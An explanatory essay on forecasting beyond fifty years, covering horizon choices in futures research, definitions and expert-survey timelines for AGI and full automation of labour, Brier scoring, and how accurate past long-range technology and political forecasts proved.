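# Forecasting events more than fifty years ahead, with transformative AI as the main case

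## What a forecast beyond fifty years is and who makes one

Official studies of the future seldom look very far ahead. *When is the future?* (Bauer 2018) examined 25 Austrian studies of the kind public bodies use to plan ahead: environmental assessments, assessments of new technologies, and foresight exercises, which set out systematically what may be coming. Horizons of 10 to 20 years were common (a horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about), and none exceeded 50. A sample this small from one country is weak evidence about practice elsewhere, but *Time and Possibility*, an essay on method in futures research (the academic study of possible futures), gives a similar range for the whole field, 5 to 50 years.

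The essay takes five reasons for stopping there from a 2005 review of time horizons by Brier. Clients do not need to look further, people cannot relate to such remote futures, and descriptions of them start to sound like science fiction. Forecasting also gets harder with distance, and because forecasts influence what people do, the longer the horizon, the more a forecast affects its own outcome. The first three reasons concern clients and audiences, and only the last two bear on whether a forecast could be right. Audiences don't usually think that far ahead anyway. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, asked 572 people in 24 countries what they think of when they hear the word "future", and the average answer was 15 years away (the median was 10).

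Bauer traces the horizons in her cases to a similar mixture: the subject matter, what anyone can know about it, the span of human experience, politics, and the area under study. She also thinks that habitually shortening them defeats the purpose of looking ahead. *The Notion of Time-Need in Futures Research* (2024) quotes a passage in which she argues that whoever limits the time under consideration exerts "authority and control" over the content of the future. For example, planners who use a twenty-year horizon for a coastal road can leave the sea level in 2090 out of their forecast.

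*Time and Possibility* instead objects to starting from a fixed number of years. It argues that one should first ask what is possible in a domain and how far anyone can track it, then set the horizon accordingly. Its example is the Future Circular Collider, a proposed particle accelerator. It is plausible that physicists will build the machine, but it is decades away. They could start to abandon it for other experiments at any moment, though this is less plausible. The more likely future is therefore the more distant one, and nobody can say which of several outcomes for physics is the plausible one once the collider is running.

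### Fields that look further

Researchers in some fields have to forecast far ahead because of what they study. United Nations demographers project the population of every country to 2100, with good reason, since most children born this year should still be alive in the 2090s. Climate researchers also use 2100 as the end date for most of their work, because carbon dioxide released now will still be warming the planet then. Economists who estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, run their models to 2300 because much of that damage falls after 2100. Nuclear waste requires looking furthest ahead. US regulations require the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, to contain its waste for 10,000 years, so panels of experts had to consider who might one day dig there.

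Unlike forecasters whose horizon is set by a half-life or a human lifespan, AI forecasters ask when something will happen, and some of the answers are far in the future. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Michie polled the participants of a lecture series in London in 1972, and most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was 50 or more years off.

### Forecast, projection, scenario

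People who write about 2100 may be making different kinds of claims. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to outdo people at every task.

A projection is a claim about what follows if stated assumptions hold. For example, one of the UN's population projections assumes that fertility in each country stays at its current level until 2100. The figures can be correct as a projection even if nobody believes that assumption, though they may be useless as a forecast. A reader who sees them in a newspaper without the assumption will take them for a forecast.

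A scenario is a coherent story about one possible future, usually given without a probability. *Time and Possibility* includes several for physics. In one, physicists build a collider and find nothing significant with it, and the disappointment sets off a revolution in the field.

Which of these to use depends on how much one knows. Van Dorsser, Walker and colleagues (2018) describe four levels of uncertainty in *Improving the link between the futures field and policymaking*. At the first level, an analyst can give a single estimate and say how sensitive it is. At the second, she can list alternative futures and attach probabilities to them. At the third, she can list plausible futures but cannot judge how probable they are, so scenarios replace forecasts. At the fourth, she knows only that she does not know. A looser term, "deep uncertainty", describes a situation in which the parties to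 a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

The scale helps locate a recurring disagreement about long-range forecasts. Someone who gives an event after 2100 a 20% chance claims to know enough to assign it a probability. A critic who thinks nobody knows enough to do that will want scenarios rather than a better estimate.

### The AI milestones

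AI forecasts use four terms, and their numbers are hard to interpret without the definitions. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on the technology's effects, people could be sure that AI had met it only after those effects had occurred.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do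 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The institute's experts have a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The sixteen-year gap comes partly from different views about AI and partly from different definitions of AGI, and nobody can tell from the two dates how much each contributes.

The other two terms come from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run since 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both terms, respondents are to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

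Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL lie more than half a century apart, although the two sound almost equivalent. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The first survey also had a gap, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its 50% point for full automation lay 122 years ahead. The gap remains in the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives its dates as 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

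Even specialists mix these definitions up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes HLMI in the 2023 survey as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier to meet than the survey's actual definition, and it comes from a survey Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, which also used the abbreviation HLMI.

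### A date as a spread of probabilities

"HLMI by 2047" summarizes a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which a given level of AI arrives. Grace and colleagues built theirs from three points per person. Half of the respondents were given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years; the other half were given intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve that rises from zero toward 100% (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so 2047 is the median, the date that the event is as likely to come before as after.

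Some of this analysis is a matter of choice. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the choices by how much they affect the result. Using a more flexible family of curves makes almost no difference, while taking the median of the individual curves instead of the mean makes a large difference. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that machines may never reach the capability being forecast.

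The tail is the part of a distribution far from the median, and at long horizons the late tail matters most. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which respondents could choose any year up to 5000. Half of them put the 50% date before 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a minority chose much later dates.

That is a tail made of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show a tail made of probability. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel of AI experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying through by the 80% gives five equal slices:

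| Period | Chance that the panel's agreement comes in this period | Chance that it has not come before | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2039 | 20% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% | 40% | 2.0% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | 20% | |

The last column is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. Take the 35 years from 2065. The chance that the event is still to come falls from 40% to 20%, so the yearly hazard is 1 − (0.20/0.40)^(1/35), or about 2%. (All of this is rough. It joins medians from two separate answers, and no single expert need hold exactly this distribution.)

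The table shows that without the "if" condition, the median moves from the headline year of 2050 to about 2057. It also shows that if the hazard stays constant between 2065 and 2100, nearly a third of the probability lies beyond 2076, which is fifty years from now.

The hazard also drops after 2065, which may be reasonable. A forecaster who expects AGI soon and then sees forty years pass without it should conclude that the problem is harder than she thought. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045, mainly because its author might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

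### Calibration and the Brier score

One test of such probabilities is calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency with which the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking this takes at least dozens of forecasts with known outcomes.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and says so, scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if AGI arrives by then and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Given her belief, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

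The forecaster cannot improve her expected score by announcing anything other than the 80% she believes. If she announces 100% to sound confident, she should expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. If she announces 50% to avoid committing herself, she gets 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster optimises her expected score only by stating the probability she believes.

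The problem at these horizons is how long a forecaster must wait for a result. If AGI does not come, she will not receive her 0.64 until the end of the century, when she will probably be dead.

### Why AI, and in what order

AI can serve as the main case for horizons beyond fifty years even though many current forecasts are for much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one group in which 90% expected HLMI by 2040. But the slow tail in the table extends past 2076, and the researchers' date for full automation of labour is also later than that. Even if AGI came next year, its effects on growth and institutions would still be unfolding a century later.

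A forecaster looking more than fifty years ahead should first check how earlier long-range forecasts turned out, then word the question so that someone can eventually settle it. A base rate, meaning how often events of the same class have happened, gives her a first estimate. She can adjust it by extrapolating economic growth, by modelling what the technology requires, and by asking experts and practised forecasters, whom she must find a way to score before the outcome is known. Estimating effects that come decades after the event is a separate task. Where she can't assign meaningful probabilities, she can write scenarios and test plans against them. Finally, she combines the results and revises them as the years pass.

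## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Everyone who will be over fifty in 2076 is already alive, so a demographer can start forecasting the number of pensioners that year by counting them. Someone forecasting the price of oil in 2076 has nothing comparable to count. How far ahead anyone can forecast depends mainly on differences like this, which a forecaster can examine before making a forecast.

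If a quantity moves up or down by a random amount each year, and each year's movement is independent of the others, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon. It is twice as large at 100 years as at 25. If the forecast assumes the wrong growth rate, the error grows at least in proportion to the horizon, so it is at least four times as large at 100 years as at 25. But some quantities drift back to a normal level after a disturbance, as unemployment usually does. For those the error levels off, and a forecast for 2100 may be hardly worse than one for 2040.

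A forecaster can test how predictable a quantity is by taking a long series of data, forecasting from a past date using only the figures up to then, and comparing her error with that of a crude rule such as "no change". But a 150-year series contains only three separate 50-year periods, which is too few to settle much. Most technologies and institutions have no such series, and the only record is what people once forecast about them.

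### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts have been as a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that supports work that may take decades to produce results. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports finding only a few studies that graded large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and he gives seven reasons why it is difficult to learn much from these studies.

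The most basic problem in judging old forecasts is vague wording. Anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another forecast from that year was that there would be "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or the wide delivery of several ordinary ones. A third was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If that refers to the internet, it came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

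Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check if nobody recorded the matching figures. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are, so nobody can check their calibration. Their forecasts usually can't be compared with a baseline, which is the score a naive method would have earned on the same questions. Without that comparison, a forecaster can look excellent by forecasting only easy things. Muehlhauser suggests getting a baseline by polling educated people at the time or by extending the previous trend in a straight line, but hardly anyone did either.

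Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate, because most exercises had no plan for checking their answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever checked them. When one method did beat another, researchers can rarely say why, because they didn't randomly assign methods to forecasters. Finally, Muehlhauser questions how relevant past forecasts are to Open Philanthropy, whose staff ask different kinds of questions than past forecasters did and have had training that those forecasters lacked.

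The accuracy of long-range forecasting is therefore unknown, rather than known to be poor. Lists of famous failures or famous successes can't settle the question, because famous forecasts may not be representative.

### Counting hits

Several researchers have still tried to count how many old forecasts came true. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American policy research centre, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the list on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts its overall accuracy at about 45%. The experts gave some of the highest grades to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts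 to homes. They gave the lowest to human hibernation, with mining by nuclear explosion not far above it.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations to arrive. His evidence is that the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so those on the main list should be above 83%. If he is right, they were very overconfident. Giving 90% to every item when 45% come true results in a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, while giving 50% to every item results in 0.25 (lower is better).

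Albright had no baseline, because nobody in 1967 asked other engineers about the same 100 items, so it is impossible to say whether 45% was better than an informed reader would have managed. His breakdown by field is more useful. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to sustained trends of rising capabilities and falling costs, which let more people learn the technology and contribute to it. However, sustained trends are easier to recognise afterwards, and one of the nine fields was bound to have the highest success rate.

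A second sample showed the same pattern, though. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though nothing in their data explained why, and that events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later. A 2012 extension for the US Defense Department favoured data trends over opinion for predicting when events would happen, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

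Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of long-term forecasts only. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts on many subjects from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. She reports that the earlier sample contained 300 technology forecasts. Her team could establish what had happened for 435 of the 769, and dropped 12 outliers from the statistical tests. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

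The success rate hardly changes with the forecast horizon. It is 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Thirty-year forecasts may still miss by more years than ten-year forecasts, because the rule allows an error of nine years at a thirty-year horizon but only three at a ten-year horizon. The success rate would therefore stay flat if errors grew in proportion to the horizon.

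Forecasts from quantitative trends did best, at 48%, and forecasts from expert opinion did much worse, at 16%. The gap may be due as much to two documents as to the methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer at the think tank RAND, and half of the successful trend forecasts come from one NASA report.

Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess. But the null model used to score random guessing treats every forecast as the date of an event, and Open Philanthropy's notes on the study show that this fits some forecasts badly. One document said that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which gives no event to date. Another, from 1975, described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations had had them since 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Muehlhauser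 finds the null models unconvincing in both this study and that of Fye and colleagues. Even a sound null model would be easy to beat, and the more important comparison for a long-range forecast is with simple extrapolation of past trends.

### Population and energy

The forecasts that Mullins graded succeeded 41% of the time in demography, 31% in energy and 18% in economics. The gap between demography and economics is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between demography and energy could be chance because there were only 32 energy forecasts. The timing rule makes variables that change slowly look less predictable than they are. For example, one forecast made in 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. But the share had already passed 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed window,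 so the forecast counts as a failure.

A better comparison is how much a mistake costs. In 1980 a US government report forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, or about 1.8% a year. A forecast from 1967 had installed power in the European Economic Community growing a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, from 3,700 to 370,000 megawatts, which is nearly 17% a year. Suppose that in each case the true growth rate was a tenth lower than the forecaster assumed. The population forecast then ends up about 4% too high, and the power forecast more than 50% too high. (The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so the population forecast was in fact about 4% too high.)

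Population also carries over from year to year, because nearly everyone alive this year will be alive next year. Energy demand depends instead on incomes, prices and policy, which a government or a cartel can change within months. An analyst can therefore reasonably give one main projection for population thirty years ahead but several scenarios for energy.

The advantage lasts about as long as a human life. Almost everyone counted in a 100-year population forecast will be born after it is made, so the total depends on how many children people not yet alive decide to have. If women have 1.8 children each instead of 2.1, births three generations later are more than a third lower. A good record at 25 years is therefore only limited evidence that the UN's population figures for 2100 are accurate.

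### Political forecasts over 25 years

The studies above graded forecasts that were not designed for grading. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock instead began collecting probabilities from political experts on questions with fixed answers, so he knew what random guessing would score. Tetlock wrote that in this project, Expert Political Judgment, accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but the decline was small. In the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the experts' probabilities missed the true frequencies by about 15 percentage points one to two years ahead and about 16 points at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. The share of variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to about 13%. People often cite the project for the stronger claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

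Tetlock had also asked a few questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, and the last came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people judged how likely it was that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for 21 candidates and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

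The researchers counted people as specialists if the topic was central to their work. By that standard, 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists on proliferation. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 were specialists on proliferation and 9 on borders. The others were educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores and the score of a rule that always predicts the base rate. That rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequencies, which nobody could have known at the time.

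| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers:** share that happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Border changes:** share that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

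On nuclear weapons, specialists were clearly more accurate than generalists. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to cases that came true and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. Specialists were also less prone to false alarms, since their forecasts above 50% were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

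Specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the base rate, with specialists giving a probability of 37% to the changes that occurred within 25 years and generalists giving 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of border changes is less developed than that of nuclear weapons. Anyone building a bomb must follow well-understood principles of nuclear engineering, but nobody knows comparable principles for when a province will break away.

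Forecasts of both borders and proliferation were less accurate the further ahead they looked, but error grew two and a half times as fast for borders, by 0.005 a year against 0.002. Part of the growth for borders arises because more borders change in 25 years than in 5, and an event with a 23% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. Comparing forecasters with the base-rate rule removes most of this effect. Forecasters' error on borders was over a third lower than the rule's at 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The proliferation specialists still had half the rule's error at 25 years.

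That is the best available evidence of skill this far ahead, but it is limited. Every success on nuclear weapons comes from the same three countries, yet the statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to give probabilities in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

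The researchers acknowledge that they chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters a chance, and a sceptic would object to that choice first. Sceptics argue that small accidents throw complex societies off course, so any run of good forecasts comes from luck or easy questions. Easy questions don't fully explain these results, because specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted only hard cases, whether those were the three countries that did get nuclear weapons or a longer list that added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. But a sceptic can accept all of that and still say that proliferation between 1988 and 2022 was a predictable exception in an unpredictable world, and the data can't rule this out.

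### From 25 years to 100

Tetlock and colleagues go on to ask how forecasters like these would do at 50 and 100 years. They fit a curve to the Brier scores:

B(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here t is the horizon, α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The score is zero at a horizon of zero and cannot exceed 1. A curve of this form through the proliferation specialists' scores at 5 and 25 years gives roughly 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100. In the researchers' own fit, the specialists' score after a century is also still well below 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. The border forecasters reach 0.25 just after 50 years.

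A score of 0.25 is easy to beat for rare events, and a stricter benchmark is the score from always forecasting the base rate. If countries kept acquiring nuclear weapons at the rate of the test period, 12% in 25 years would become 23% in 50 and 40% in 100, and the base-rate rule would score about 0.18 at 50 years and 0.24 at 100. The specialists' projected scores are still much better. For borders, the rule would score 0.24 at 50 years, so the forecasters would have almost no advantage over it.

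If the curve holds, the calculation therefore favours the specialists. But it rests on three horizons from two overlapping periods, which Tetlock and colleagues themselves describe as placid. It also assumes that the questions will still make sense. Several of the forecasts that Mullins graded stopped making sense within a few decades because they concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, or used gross national product, a measure that went out of use in the 1990s. Many more will do so over a century, and a smooth curve does not account for that.

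The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% and the generalists 18%. No one used one in combat by 2022, so the specialists scored better. For 2047 and 2097, it makes little difference which group one trusts, because the specialists gave 29% for 50 years and 40% for 100, and the generalists gave 30% and 42%.

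The groups' forecasts converge mainly because the generalists' figures rise too slowly. At a constant yearly risk, an 18% chance over 25 years becomes 33% over 50 and 55% over 100. The specialists' 11% becomes 21% and 37%, which is about what they forecast for 100 years but rather less than they forecast for 50. People commonly underestimate how risk adds up over time, and the mistake matters more over long horizons.

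A nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 on this question and the generalists 0.73. Over a calm quarter-century, the forecasters who gave disasters the lowest probability score best, and their scores can't show whether they were right or lucky. A longer period is more likely to include such a disaster, so the ranking from a calm period is a poor guide to whom to believe about the next hundred years.

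A 25-year record suggests that specialists who beat the base rate on a slow variable with known causes will probably still beat it at 50 years. It gives little reason to believe any particular error figure for 100 years. Institutions still need forecasts over such long periods. Lunsford and West, two economists who study long-horizon forecasts, note that the US Social Security Administration projects several economic variables 75 years ahead. The agency publishes low-cost, intermediate and high-cost versions.

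### Signs that a variable is forecastable

The arrival of transformative AI shows few of the signs of predictability listed below, since it is a single event with no history of its own and may depend on a few companies. Some of the things it requires, such as cheaper computation, show more of them.

- Much of the outcome already exists on the day of the forecast, like the pensioners of 2076.
- A growth rate that is wrong by a tenth would still leave a usable answer at the end of the horizon.
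- The variable tends to return to a normal level or path after a disturbance.
- It adds up many separate decisions, so that no single government or firm can reverse it.
- Someone has measured it in the same way for several times the length of the horizon, and will probably still be measuring it at the end.
- Specialists can say what causes it to change, and have beaten generalists at shorter horizons.
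- Past forecasts beat a crude rule, and their lead shrank slowly as the horizon grew.

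## Wording the question

The people who judge a forecast for 2100 will not be able to ask the forecaster what she meant. She has to specify in advance what counts as the event, what she assumes about the world in the meantime, who will decide whether the event happened, and what they should do if the data they need no longer exist. These choices affect the forecast itself as well as how it is judged. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about "occupations" instead of "tasks", their estimate of when machines would outperform people changed by decades.

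### Capability, deployment or transformation

A forecast about AGI may be about what the technology can do, whether people have put it to work, or whether it has transformed society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters to differences in which of these they are forecasting. It adds that people with similar training and the same data still disagree when they share a definition.

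A machine might be able to do a bookkeeper's job by 2040, keep most companies' books by 2055, and change how the economy works only decades later. Astral Codex Ten defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It says personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most. For AI, it gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10, but no 75% figure, because by then other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. Any question about deployment in 2100 has the same weakness, since it assumes that there will still be jobs and companies for AI to enter.

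Capability is simpler to forecast than deployment because the forecaster can ignore laws, prices and habits, but it is harder to judge because someone has to test machines on work that nobody has given them. Deployment leaves records such as payrolls and hours worked, but these can mislead because hours also fall when people get rich and retire early. Nobody can judge transformation unless the question specifies a measure, such as a growth rate for the world economy.

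The share of work that a question specifies matters as much as the kind of claim. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, who were asked when AI systems could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do, at the level of a typical human. The median answers for an even chance were 10, 25 and 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% was therefore expected to take as long as reaching 90%, so the answer to a question about "all" work depends mostly on the few hardest tasks. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave an answer for 99% that was counted as "never", compared with 5 for 50%.

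### Four waves of the same questions

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Nearly all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* match those of 2016 and 2022. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The later two added three more conferences and a journal. The dates in the table are when the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

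| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest wave and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

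The HLMI question asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question asks when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task" better and at lower cost than people can.

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. If respondents had read both questions as describing the same event, the dates should have moved together. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, HLMI by 18 years and FAOL by 66.

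### Why occupations come so long after tasks

The two dates are hard to reconcile if taken literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people and then take several generations to become able to do their jobs. He points out that AI would already be doing the AI research for two of those generations.

Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the wording alone, or from respondents seeing less connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. They also point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption about undisturbed science. And before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to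 be automated. Respondents who have just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date.

The assumption about science cannot explain the gap by itself. AI Impacts reanalysed the 2023 data and, using the original method, put HLMI at 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110, and FAOL at 20% by 2051 and 50% by 2110. (The published date for a 50% chance of FAOL is 2116.) Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that respondents gave lower figures for FAOL only because a disaster such as war might stop research first. The chance of such a disaster would have to be 60% by about 2050 to cut 50% to 20%, but only about 38% by 2110 to cut 80% to 50%. This is inconsistent, because the chance that a disaster has happened can't fall as the date moves later. A 60% chance of such a disaster within three decades is also implausible.

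The pooling method doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap also appears in the individual answers. Among respondents who had to name a year, the median time to an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are also unlikely to be the cause.

Some respondents may have considered adoption despite being told not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If analysts reviewing the field can misread the definition this way, so can a researcher who spends 15 minutes on a survey.

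Answers to another question support the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But areas of AI research are not occupations, and automating surgery or plumbing may need advances that no respondent was considering.

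The reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. Its combined median is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The argument for combining them is that people will quote a single date anyway and choose the one they like. Of seven papers that cited at least one of the two results, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined median doesn't estimate the date of either.

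The combined date also hides how divided respondents are about occupations. AI Impacts looked at their implied probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large group near zero and another near 100%. The combined date falls between the two groups and reflects the views of few people in either. It is safer to quote both dates, each with the wording of its question.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

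AI Impacts also gets different dates depending on whether it asks people for years or for probabilities. People asked for probabilities have consistently implied later dates. In 2023, their pooled forecast put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for people asked for years.

The raw answers show the same inconsistency. A random half of the respondents was asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and the median answer was 30%. The other half was asked when the chance would reach 50%, and the median answer was 20 years.

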